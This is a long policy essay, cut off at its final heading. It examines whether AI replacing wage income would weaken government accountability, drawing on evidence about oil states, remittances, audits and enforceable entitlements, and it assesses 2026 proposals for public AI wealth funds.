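In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond money. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that economies and states cannot run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

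Soldiers and police are their most important example. A government cannot safely mistreat the people it recruits its army from, because soldiers may refuse to shoot or may let someone else take power. If AI systems did the surveillance and autonomous weapons did the fighting, a government would have less to fear from disobedience or a coup. This could happen without anyone planning it, as ministries adopt AI because it is cheaper or because a rival country has it, and companies adopt it because their competitors have. Elections might continue, and people might be richer than ever, while AI systems drafted and interpreted laws that few people understood.

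Kulveit and colleagues also warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could make things worse. The payments would solve the problem of lost wages, but they would also give the state economic leverage over its citizens just as citizens lost theirs over the state.

### Norway, Oman and pensioners

Some oil states serve their people very well. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per resident. Even among autocracies, countries with similar resource rents have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

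Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest bureaucracy when it found oil. They cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine think such a ruler could go back to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would give him little reason to fear revolt.

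The reply about Norway is a large concession. If strong democracies mostly escape the oil curse, they have a decent chance of avoiding similar harm from AI, and the danger is greatest where people already have little say. The reply about Oman is more convincing. Omanis got good clinics because their ruler decided to provide them, and they could not have voted him out if he had decided otherwise.

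Citizens of a democracy would also keep their votes, and pensioners show that votes can be enough to protect an income. Pensioners have stopped working and usually pay less income tax than they used to, yet many rich democracies spend more on pensions than on schools, and politicians are afraid to cut pensions. The intelligence curse argument implies that governments would have abandoned pensioners by now.

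Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that votes still count because governments still need people in other ways. They argue that as citizens contribute less, a government loses less by taking away their freedoms. Pensioners are a poor test of this claim because they have working children and most workers expect to retire, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger people whose work it needs. No democracy has yet governed a population whose work it could do without. Pensioners do, however, weaken the simpler claim that governments only look after people who bring in revenue.

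*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for a different reason. They all assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence, but people who are losing their jobs might use their remaining influence to slow AI down or secure a share of its profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend some of their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, and governments to fear falling behind other countries. Public resistance and these pressures against it are both possible. Voters would have the most leverage early on, while employers and governments still needed most of them, but they would have the least reason to use it then because few would have lost anything yet.

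### How far displacement has gone by late 2026

In the United States, workers' share of national income is at a record low, but most people who want a job still have one.

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures cited in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from producing the country's output. The article adds that workers will probably receive less than half of the country's income over 2026 as a whole, for the first time in figures going back to 1929. Corporate profits rose by $206 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter, after a rise of $384 billion the quarter before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd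 Quarter 2026* (2026).

AI can explain only part of the decline. The share was 53.0% in 2021, 51.7% in 2022 and 50.9% in 2025, according to the official annual series republished in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. So 1.3 of the 2.1 points lost since 2021 were lost in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year.

A separate measure for businesses shows an even longer decline, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that this share was 63.9% in early 2000 and that the 2026 figure is the lowest since records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labor's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. That claim looks too strong, though they used a different measure. Much of the decline since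 2000 happened well before AI could write usable text.

Workers' share of income can also fall without anyone losing a job. Suppose a country's income grows from 100 to 110 while total pay grows from 51 to 54.6. Everyone may still have a job and earn more, but workers' share has fallen from 51% to 49.6%. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) describes a similar case, a productivity boom in which output grew faster than wages. The economist Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon says the productivity gains so far predate AI (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably be growing much faster.

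The jobs data are mixed. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of over 90,000. Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Insurance, which has a lot of paperwork that AI could do, had lost jobs for 13 months in a row, but AI is only one possible reason. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that massive investment in AI has helped create factory jobs. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, less than prices did.

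Low unemployment could hide some displacement, because the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million in a year, or about 0.6%. An economist quoted by Carbonaro attributes the decline to an aging workforce and lower immigration. Some people may have left because AI took their work and they couldn't find other jobs, but the monthly figures don't measure how many.

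Direct studies of AI's effects on work have found them mainly among young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of other workers. That fits Drago and Laine's prediction that firms will stop hiring juniors before they lay anyone off. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark. Both studies used data from before the AI agents of 2026, so the effects may be larger now.

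About half of US national income still goes to employees, whose wages the government can tax, and employers still compete to hire them. The United States therefore doesn't yet resemble the country in the argument, and its experience so far can't show what happens to accountability when those conditions end.

### Four routes from AI companies to households

How the money would reach people affects which of the existing findings are relevant.

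| Route | Who could cut people's income | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The state taxes AI companies and pays citizens | Whoever controls the budget | Oil revenue, Alaska's dividend, cash transfers |
| Citizens own shares in AI companies | The companies; the state, by taxing dividends | Alaska's fund if the state holds the shares, remittances if individuals do |
| AI companies pay people directly | The companies | Remittances, privately funded cash experiments |
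| The country hosts no AI company | Foreign governments and companies | Foreign aid, remittances |

Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues, mostly worry about payments from the state. Evidence from oil towns in Brazil and Colombia suggests that officials would spend AI revenue less well than they spend taxes collected from residents. Evidence from Alaska suggests that voters would resist cuts to their checks much more than cuts to their schools. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can move abroad, so the government might have to listen to AI companies more closely than oil states listen to oil companies.

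If individuals owned the shares, companies would pay them dividends directly, and officials could reach the money only by taxing or seizing it, as with remittances. But people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of owners ended up with much of the wealth. If the state held the shares for everyone, as Alaska does, people couldn't sell them, but politicians would decide how much to pay out.

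Payments made directly by AI companies would also bypass officials, but a company is a very different source from a relative abroad. A company that paid 50 million people every month could practice a private form of clientelism by asking them to oppose a tax on it or support a friendly candidate. The American experiment in which non-profit organizations paid people $1,000 a month found no effect on political participation, but those organizations wanted nothing from recipients, so the result is weak evidence about payers that do.

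Most countries host no leading AI company and would have few AI profits to tax. They could tax sales of AI services or rely on payments from richer governments. Those payments would be foreign aid, and the donors would answer to their own voters. When aid disappeared from the Ugandan prime minister's office in 2012, foreign donors punished the government, and Ugandans had little part in the punishment.

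These countries could lose remittances as well, since migrants can send money home only while someone abroad employs them. If Drago and Laine are right that robots will lag behind software, builders and fruit pickers would keep their jobs longer than office workers. In that case, remittances might continue for some time in a country like Tajikistan, where many migrants do manual work in Russia. Countries that sell call-center work or programming to foreign companies might lose income sooner.

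### The model with AI income

Abdih and colleagues' remittance model can also describe AI income that does not come from the treasury. In the earlier example, the family earned 100 and paid 30% in tax, and officials diverted a tenth of the family's total income. The remaining tax revenue paid for a service such as schooling.

Suppose AI reduces the family's earnings from 100 to 40, and the family receives 80 from a foreign AI company. Its total income is now 120, so officials divert 12. If the transfer is untaxed, the government collects 30% of 40, which is 12. Officials divert all of it, leaving nothing for the school. If the government can tax the transfer at 30% too, it collects 36 and spends 24 on the school.

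| | Earns 100 | Earns 40, receives 80 untaxed | Earns 40, receives 80 taxed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 30 | 12 | 36 |
| Officials divert | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Public provision of the service | 20 | 0 | 24 |
| Family's own purchases of the service | 7 | 32.4 | 8.4 |
| Family's other spending | 63 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

In the untaxed case, corruption explains little of the school's collapse. The government loses 18 in tax because earnings fall, while officials take only 2 more than before. This suggests that public services depend more on whether governments manage to tax AI income, wherever it arises, than on whether families become less watchful.

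The family is also better off than before in both AI cases, even without a public school, because the model assumes a private one is just as good. But a family that lost its wages and received no transfer would have only 28 after tax, no public school, and little chance of paying for a private one.

These figures assume that officials are no greedier than before. Kulveit and colleagues in effect argue that officials would become greedier, because citizens could no longer do much to stop them. If so, it matters a great deal whether the 80 passes through the treasury. The next table shows how much officials divert, depending on the share of the country's total income they would like to take. In the last column, the government collects the 80 and splits what officials don't divert between cash payments and the school.

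| Share officials would like to take | 80 from outside, untaxed | 80 from outside, taxed at 30% | 80 through the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30% | 12 | 36 | 36 |
| 50% | 12 | 36 | 60 |

When the share is 10%, officials take the same amount by either route. When it is 50%, they would like to take 60, but if the money comes from outside they can't divert more than they collect in tax. If the 80 goes through the treasury, they can take the full 60, which leaves the family with 60 in cash and services instead of 108. So untaxed money from outside protects families from greedy officials but leaves nothing for public services. The numbers are illustrative, and officials might respond by raising the tax rate. The model also leaves out the risk that the outside payer stops paying.

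### Where the comparison with remittances breaks down

Remittances usually add to a family's earnings, whereas AI income would replace them. A woman in Honduras who gets $300 from her sister may still sell food at the market, and her husband may still drive a truck. Their work gives them reasons to care about roads, prices and the local police, and the government needs people like them. If AI income replaced their wages, the family might have the same amount to spend but no job that brought them into contact with the state or let them put pressure on it. Evidence that remittances leave people engaged in politics therefore doesn't show that people without work would stay engaged.

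Remittances are also small relative to GDP in most countries. In the model, transfers make up two thirds of the family's income, a larger share than remittances make up of GDP even in Tajikistan. Estimates of how corruption changes when remittances rise by 1% of GDP come almost entirely from countries far below that level, so applying them to a country that lived mainly on transfers would be a guess.

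Remittances come from millions of migrants who each decide separately. No official can persuade all of them to stop, and no sender provides enough money to set conditions for a whole country. AI income would come from a government or a handful of companies, so one budget crisis or stock market crash could cut everyone's income at once. The finding that remittances free poor voters from party brokers depends on the brokers having no influence over the sender. It might apply to income from individually owned shares, but it doesn't apply to a payment that officials can withdraw.

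The biggest difference may be the loss of bargaining power. Remittance recipients can still strike, and if their government treats them badly, they can follow their relatives abroad, taking their labor with them. If AI did most work, a strike would cost employers little, and other countries would have less reason to admit foreign workers. A government might be glad to see people leave, since it would have fewer payments to make. People wouldn't all lose bargaining power at the same time. While automation was partial, electricians and data center technicians might have more of it than ever, but governments could satisfy them without giving anything to everyone else.

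Recipients and their relatives also serve in the army and the police. Burkina Faso's president fell in 2014 partly because soldiers didn't protect him from protesters, whereas Iran's security forces obeyed orders to shoot in 2019. Remittances may have helped people to protest, but the outcome depended on what soldiers and police did. Research on remittances covers only countries where rulers needed soldiers and police, so it can't show how protesters would fare against a government that didn't need them.

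AI income would have one advantage over remittances if everyone received the same amount. Remittances reach only some families, and those with enough money can replace bad public services with private ones while their neighbors cannot. With an equal AI income, there would be no separate group of better-off recipients to leave the public schools. A cut would also hurt everyone at once, as it does in Alaska, which makes it easier for people to object together. But if people could sell their shares, the income might not stay equal and universal for long.

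## Which institutions keep a government responsive when it does not live on taxes from work?

No institution has yet fully replaced the responsiveness a government loses when it stops needing its citizens' work, but some replace part of it. Those with the best evidence tell people exactly what officials owe them or have stolen from them, and let courts or voters act on that information. The best-known proposal for oil states is to pay oil revenue to citizens and tax some of it back. It is appealing in theory, but no country has tried it on a large scale.

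### Paying the money out and taxing some of it back

Alaska, Iran and Mongolia paid citizens without taxing the payments. In 2003 the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed going further in Nigeria. Every citizen would have a constitutional right to an equal share of the oil revenue, and the government would have to fund itself through taxes. They expected officials to steal some of the payments, but people who did not receive theirs could go to court.

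Sandbu (2012), in *Direct distribution of natural resource revenues as a policy for peacebuilding*, describes a related scheme, natural wealth accounts, in which the government pays out all resource revenue and then taxes it. He expects the payment to show people how much money there is, as an amount per person they can grasp, and the tax to make them care about the part they give up. Moss, Lambert and Majerowicz (2015), in *Oil to Cash*, suggest printing the sums on a card. In their example, a country of 10 million people earns $1 billion from oil, pays out half and taxes the payments at 20%, so each person keeps $40.

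That leaves most of the government's oil money outside the tax system. The table compares their example with a full payout that leaves everyone with the same $40.

| | Payment per person | Tax per person | Government's oil money | Share of it that citizens paid as tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps everything | $0 | $0 | $1 billion | 0% |
| Pays out half, taxes 20% | $50 | $10 | $600 million | 17% |
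| Pays out everything, taxes 60% | $100 | $60 | $600 million | 100% |

If the theory is right, the last version should produce much more scrutiny than the middle one, although everyone ends up with the same amount of money under both. It would also be harder to win political support for, since people would see the government take $60 from them.

*Direct Redistribution, Taxation, and Accountability in Oil-Rich Economies* (Devarajan, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2011) explains the effect of taxes on accountability mainly through information. In its model, people decide how much effort to put into watching the government without knowing how much oil money it has. The less certain they are, the less worthwhile watching seems. Someone who pays a tax knows the government has at least that money, so she watches more closely. But a high tax leaves her less money to spend on watching, and in the paper's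 simulations scrutiny peaks at a tax rate of about 20%.

A payment that follows a published rule would give people this information even without a tax. If the rule divides half the revenue among 10 million people and each gets $50, anyone can work out that total revenue was $1 billion. The tax may not add much motivation either. In the Kampala games, telling people that part of the oil money was their own share raised their demands about as much as taxing them did.

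Devarajan and colleagues also compared 94 countries and found that where tax revenue was higher by 10% of GDP, the World Bank's "voice and accountability" score was about half a standard deviation higher, after accounting for oil, income and region. This could be because people in freer countries are more willing to pay tax. The taxes were also mostly on work, trade and consumption, not on money the government had just handed out. The data barely show the predicted decline at high tax rates, which would start at about 49% of GDP.

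### Can people refuse to pay?

A tax gives people bargaining power if they can withhold it. *Taxation, Accountability, and Cash Transfers* (Devarajan and Do, 2021) presents a model in which people can withhold taxes and even corrupt officials might choose to pay citizens.

Suppose a government gets 50 from oil and could collect another 30 in tax if people trusted it. Officials could gain 45 by stealing, but people who saw it would stop paying tax. Since officials would lose only 30 in tax, they steal, and people expect this and don't pay. Now suppose the government gives 30 of the oil money to citizens, who will then pay 60 in tax if they trust it. An honest government still has 80 to spend, but stealing would now cost officials 60 in tax, so they stay honest and people pay. Giving away oil money makes the government depend on taxes, which gives citizens a reason to trust it.

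This works only if the government needs more money than the resource brings in. In the model that Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens* summarizes, a government with enough resource revenue has no reason to give any of it away, so it stays corrupt and people refuse to pay tax. A government with very large AI revenues would be in the same position. The model also assumes that people can refuse to pay. Moss and colleagues suggest that governments might start by withholding the tax from the payment, which is practical but leaves citizens nothing to refuse. They want people to pay it directly later.

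Remittances already go straight to households, yet Abdih and colleagues found more corruption in countries that received more of them. They conclude only that paying money out can't be the remedy when the money is remittances, but their finding raises the possibility that officials would also keep neglecting schools if governments paid out oil money. Their data are weak evidence, and remittances differ from a taxed dividend because the government doesn't tax them directly and families learn nothing about the public budget from them. The finding therefore casts more doubt on untaxed payments than on the full proposal of a taxed dividend.

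*Sharing the Wealth* (Gupta, Segura-Ubiergo and Flores 2014) raises other problems. Officials who steal from the budget can steal from the payments too. Venezuela's state oil company paid for social programs outside the budget, and some studies found as much corruption in those programs as in the budget. Paying out the money also takes it away from services. Ghana's resource revenue was about 5% of GDP, and dividing it equally would have raised the income of the poorest tenth by about 25%, but these are also the people who most need public clinics. Sandbu replies that payments should be compared with how governments of resource-rich countries actually behave, and that even a badly flawed payment system might do better. This reply is fair for countries where officials steal most of the oil money, but weak for those with decent schools.

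ECDPM's *Direct cash transfers to avoid the resource curse* doubts that poor people would demand more of their government, because they pay little or no tax. Taxing everyone's dividend would solve this problem in principle, but a token tax on a small payment may not feel like much of a loss.

In 2009 Nigeria considered giving people in the Niger Delta a 10% stake in the government's oil ventures. Sandbu thought this promising, but feared that putting the money in community trust funds instead of paying people cash would recreate corruption locally. Nigeria chose the trusts in a 2021 law, and oil companies fund them with 3% of their yearly operating costs.

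### Savings funds and who can break the rules

Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. By law, money can leave the fund only through the national budget, after a vote in parliament. A separate guideline, which isn't a law, limits the amount. According to the IMF, the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year, roughly the fund's expected return after inflation. Parliament adopted the guideline in 2001 at 4%, the government lowered it to 3% in 2017, and spending went above it during the pandemic.

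The arrangement works mostly by limiting how much of a windfall the government can spend at once. If the oil price jumps and Norway earns an extra $10 billion, the guideline lets the government spend only about $300 million more a year, so a minister has little to gain from a boom just before an election. In 2026 the government raised its oil price forecast from $67 to $91 a barrel and said the extra revenue should go into the fund, according to *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26*. The Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* shows that it planned to spend 2.7% of the fund that year, down from 2.8% in the adopted budget.

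People can follow how the fund is used because officials publish its value and each year's spending as one percentage that journalists can check. The government also still needs other revenue. The Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* put fund spending at 26.8% of the proposed budget, so nearly three quarters had to come from elsewhere, mostly from taxes on people and companies in the rest of the economy. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall while it still relies mainly on taxes, but not what would happen if the fund paid for nearly everything.

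In late 2025 Norway's minority government missed a deadline for agreeing on its budget because parties disagreed about oil drilling and the fund's investments in Israel, and the prime minister faced a possible confidence vote (Reuters' *Norway government budget in peril over oil, wealth fund's Israel investments* (2025)). Officials who want to spend the fund also have to win arguments like this one in public.

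Chad had stricter rules on paper. In 1999, to get World Bank support for an oil pipeline, its parliament passed a law that put 10% of the main oil revenues into a fund for future generations and reserved most of the rest for areas such as health and education. A committee that included people from outside the government had to approve the spending. At the end of 2005, facing rebels and short of cash, the government had parliament abolish the fund and add security to the permitted uses. The World Bank froze loans and an oil account, and Chad threatened to stop exporting oil. The two sides compromised, but in 2008 Chad repaid the Bank early and the Bank withdrew. Benefits Canada's *Managing Sovereign Wealth With Corrupt Leaders* argues that the fund was unlikely to work while the country's basic institutions were breaking down.

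Parliament could change the rules in both countries. In Norway, a government that emptied the fund would probably lose the next election, while Chad's president didn't face that risk. A bank was the main outsider able to punish him, but its loans mattered less as the oil money grew.

### Entitlements people can enforce

When a benefit is fixed, people know what they should receive and can tell when an official is cheating them. Indonesia used to sell cheap rice to poor families, but village officials often gave them less than they were due and charged more. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues ran an experiment in more than 550 villages in which the government mailed eligible families a card explaining the program. In villages with cards, eligible families received 26% more subsidy, and ineligible families didn't receive less. The researchers think this was mainly because families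 bargained harder with officials once they had proof of what they were owed.

This is among the best evidence for any design here, because the villages were chosen at random and the families gained bargaining power without paying or earning anything. But the cards helped families against village officials who were breaking the national government's rules. The cards would not have helped if the national government itself had cut the subsidy.

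Courts can sometimes stop a national government from letting benefits lose their value as prices rise. In 2012 Germany's constitutional court ruled on cash benefits for asylum seekers, which hadn't changed since 1993 although prices had risen by more than 30%. The court held that everyone in Germany, foreigners included, has a right to a minimum that allows a dignified life, and it ordered higher payments immediately. A single adult's benefits rose by about half.

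Asylum seekers couldn't vote, and the law limited their right to work, so the government had little to fear from them and collected little tax from them. The ruling is therefore a closer comparison for people whose work nobody needs than most of the evidence from oil states. The outcome was also the opposite of Iran's, where inflation eroded a fixed payment and no court restored it. But the judges could enforce only a minimum, and only because the government obeys them. In 2024 parliament doubled the time asylum seekers must wait for benefits close to ordinary welfare, from 18 to 36 months.

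When payments depend on a leader's decision, people have much less to enforce. In October 2024 Guyana's president announced a one-off payment of 200,000 Guyanese dollars for each household, from a budget enlarged by oil revenue. About a week later he changed it to 100,000 for each adult. Many people were better off after the change, but nobody could have sued over either version.

### Audits and published budgets

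In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by public lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money, and publishing the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared towns whose reports came out before the 2004 local elections with towns audited afterwards. Where auditors found two cases of corruption, publishing them before the election cut the mayor's chance of reelection by about 7 percentage points. In towns with a local radio station, the drop was about 11 points, while mayors with clean reports gained about 17.

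The audited money didn't come from local taxes, so voters can punish misuse of a windfall when they know about it. Together with the radio result, this supports the idea that voters usually lack information rather than motivation. In a later study with Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. They attribute this mostly to mayors' fear of prosecution, since an audit made legal action more likely. Mayors who couldn't run for re-election stole more than those who could.

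De la Cuesta and colleagues note that efforts to inform voters about government performance have had mixed success. In a Mexican experiment by Alberto Chong and colleagues, flyers reporting corruption lowered the incumbent party's vote, but also turnout and the challengers' vote. People who learn that a mayor is corrupt may decide that all politicians are. Brazil's auditors could help honest mayors as well as hurt corrupt ones, perhaps because voters trusted the auditors.

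Publishing budgets costs less than auditing them, but people need figures they can check. In Uganda in the early 1990s, primary schools received on average 13% of a central grant meant for them. The government then began publishing the transfers in newspapers and told schools to post what they had received. By 2001 schools were getting more than 80%. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that schools nearer a newspaper outlet did better, although Paul Hubbard pointed out that the government and its donors changed much else about school funding at the time. Parents could compare the published sum with what their own school got, which is much easier than judging whether a national budget is honest.

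Audits also need somebody to keep ordering them. Brazil held its audit lotteries less often after 2010, and few voters are likely to punish a government for not ordering audits.

### Local taxes and matched donations

Market vendors in Lira paid the town for garbage collection and quickly noticed when it stopped. López García argues in *Migrant Remittances and Local Taxes in Latin America* that local governments can build trust most easily through quick improvements such as mended roads, extra bus routes or more frequent waste collection. Local taxes also don't depend on having a job, so a family that lived on payments could still pay a property tax or a water fee, and would have the same reason as the vendors to complain about bad service.

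Some research has found that Brazilian municipalities where residents help decide how to spend the budget collect more property tax. Sónia Gonçalves also found that municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting spent more on health and sanitation and had fewer infant deaths. These municipalities may already have been better run, but infant deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers.

The weakness of local taxes and fees is that they raise little money. Local governments in Latin America and the Caribbean collect only 7.6% of public revenue on average, and most depend on central transfers. A town that got nearly all its money from a national government with AI revenue would lose little if residents stopped paying fees. Many small local charges can also fall hard on poor people.

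Mexico tried to get similar scrutiny from people who had left. Under its three-for-one program, which became national in 2002, the federal, state and municipal governments each added a peso for every peso a migrant club gave to a public project in its hometown, so a club that raised $25,000 for a well could direct $100,000 in spending. Clubs knew what the well should cost and wanted to see it built, and officials who wasted the money risked losing the next donation. According to López García, earlier research on Mexico linked active involvement in such projects to greater awareness of local government and more trust in it.

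But the matching let donors steer public money. Francisco Javier Aparicio and Covadonga Meseguer found that the program favored municipalities run by the party that held the presidency, and that poorer municipalities were less likely to take part. The poorest places often have few migrants abroad and so no club to apply. If public funds cover three quarters of the cost, villages without a club help pay for wells in villages that have one. The federal government ended the program's funding in 2020.

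### Keeping better-off families in public services

Albert Hirschman began thinking about exit and voice because of Nigeria's railway. It ran badly despite competition from trucks, and he concluded that the competition was part of the problem. The customers who would have complained most switched to trucks, and because the state covered the railway's losses, losing them hardly hurt its managers.

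A public school funded by AI revenue would be in a similar position. If the parents most able to press for better teaching moved their children to private schools, the school would lose its critics without losing any of its budget. To keep those parents, the school would have to be good enough that paying for a private one seemed a waste. This mainly protects parents' motivation to press for better teaching, but it also helps families who could never have left, because officials can't easily cut a service for the poor without also cutting it for people who know lawyers and journalists.

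The evidence that broad coverage sustains support for public programs is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In 1998 Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme found that rich countries whose welfare programs covered everyone redistributed more than countries that targeted the poor, and they argued that broad coverage kept the middle class willing to pay. In 2013 Ive Marx and colleagues used newer data from more countries and found no clear relationship. The earlier pattern may also have arisen because countries with broad programs have voters who favor redistribution. Once better-off families leave a public service, its quality is hard to restore, because the people who would have to vote for the spending no longer use it.

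### Do strong institutions have to come first?

Norway's institutions were already strong when it found oil in 1969, and it didn't set up its oil fund until 1990. Gupta and colleagues similarly note that Alaska started its dividend from a position of strength, not as a remedy for bad government. Devarajan and colleagues advise against their own scheme in countries with extremely weak governance and hardly any tax system.

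Botswana partly contradicts this. It was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966, a year before prospectors found diamonds there. It has held regular elections since independence and spent much of its diamond money on schools, roads and clinics. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson attribute this partly to older institutions, such as village assemblies where people could criticize their chief. So a poor country can manage a windfall well, though perhaps only if it already has some tradition of holding leaders to account. But the same party governed Botswana for 58 years, until 2024, when it lost power after diamond sales slumped.

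Ghana passed its main oil revenue law in 2011, four years after discovering oil and months after production began. The law created savings funds and an independent committee of citizens to monitor the spending. The committee has published reports of unfinished and poorly built projects. Writing the rules early gave Ghanaians this information, but the committee can't prosecute anyone, so punishing officials still depends on prosecutors and elections.

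Sandbu thinks weak states sometimes get a chance to introduce automatic payments to citizens. One chance comes before new revenue arrives, when few officials depend on it. Another comes after a war with no clear winner, when rivals who distrust each other may prefer automatic payments to letting either side control the treasury. Moss and colleagues also consider new producers good candidates for such payments, along with competitive democracies. The OECD advises setting up a fund to smooth out volatile revenue before paying any of it to citizens.

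Good timing helped Norway and Ghana, but Chad also wrote its rules before the oil flowed. Chad's rules lasted about two years after exports began, because the people who could punish the government for breaking them were mostly foreign. Having independent courts, a free press and elections that can remove a government before the money arrives probably matters more than having the laws written by then. Countries that already have these institutions could still add audits and enforceable entitlements while most of their revenue comes from people who work.

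## What would current proposals for sharing AI income do to accountability?

Most current proposals for sharing AI income would let legislators decide each year what people get. Several would also make the government a part-owner of companies it is supposed to regulate. Putting shares in people's own names would better protect their income from officials, but such plans so far involve small sums.

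In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a voluntary promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, such as those above 1% of world output. That threshold would be about $1.2 trillion a year today, several times what any company earns. No leading AI company has publicly signed such a clause. The Windfall Trust, which shares the name, runs working groups on economic policy for AI and is one of 14 organizations that received grants announced in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI once had a related rule that capped its investors' returns and left the rest to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A windfall clause depends on the company keeping its word, and the people it is meant to benefit would have little power to enforce it.

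### A public fund that owns AI companies

In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory" and didn't say where the fund's money would come from. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has elsewhere suggested that companies above a certain value hand over 2.5% of that value in shares every year, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. A fund that received those shares and never sold any would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28.

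Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company immediately. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, a company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned 50%. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving every existing owner's stake. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

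That is difficult because the fund cannot be required to sell shares to make payouts. If it sold none, the cash would have to come from company dividends, and fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none. Dividends worth 1% of the companies' value would bring in $70 billion, or about $200 per person.

Congress would also have to approve the money every year and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of checks. The bill cites Alaska as a precedent, though the dividends it lists fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

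The bill has stronger safeguards on who would control the shares. Seven commissioners, no more than four from one party, would cast the fund's votes and publish every vote at least quarterly. Citizens could see how the commission voted, but could punish it only through the president and Congress, who choose its members. The president could remove a commissioner only for reasons such as neglect of duty. That limit may not protect commissioners much, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits were pending.

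Supporters think ownership would give the public power that taxes don't. Legal scholars who had proposed a similar tax write on LPE Project that ownership would give the public a voice inside the largest AI companies. But it would also give the public a reason to want those companies regulated less strictly. Suppose regulators delay a dangerous model and the $7 trillion fund loses 10% of its value. At a 5% payout, everyone's check shrinks by about $100. Each citizen would notice the loss and have a small reason to oppose the delay, while the accident it might prevent would be hard to see.

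The same problem arises with much smaller shareholdings. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would then have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Days before the report, Washington had delayed the release of one. Altman wants other leading American AI developers to give 5% as well, but none had indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. The Sanders bill addresses part of this by forbidding the use of its fund to rescue AI companies. A fund that invested in thousands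 of companies, as Norway's does, would also have less to lose from strict rules on AI, but it would give the public less say in AI companies.

Funds are popular anyway. In a June 2026 survey cited by Schena (2026), about seven in ten Americans favored making AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund. In April 2026, Canada announced its first national fund, with C$25 billion for projects such as energy and critical minerals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). That is about C$600 per Canadian. Critics quoted by The Logic call it a "sovereign debt fund" because the government is running a deficit.

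### Taxing AI companies, AI use or shopping

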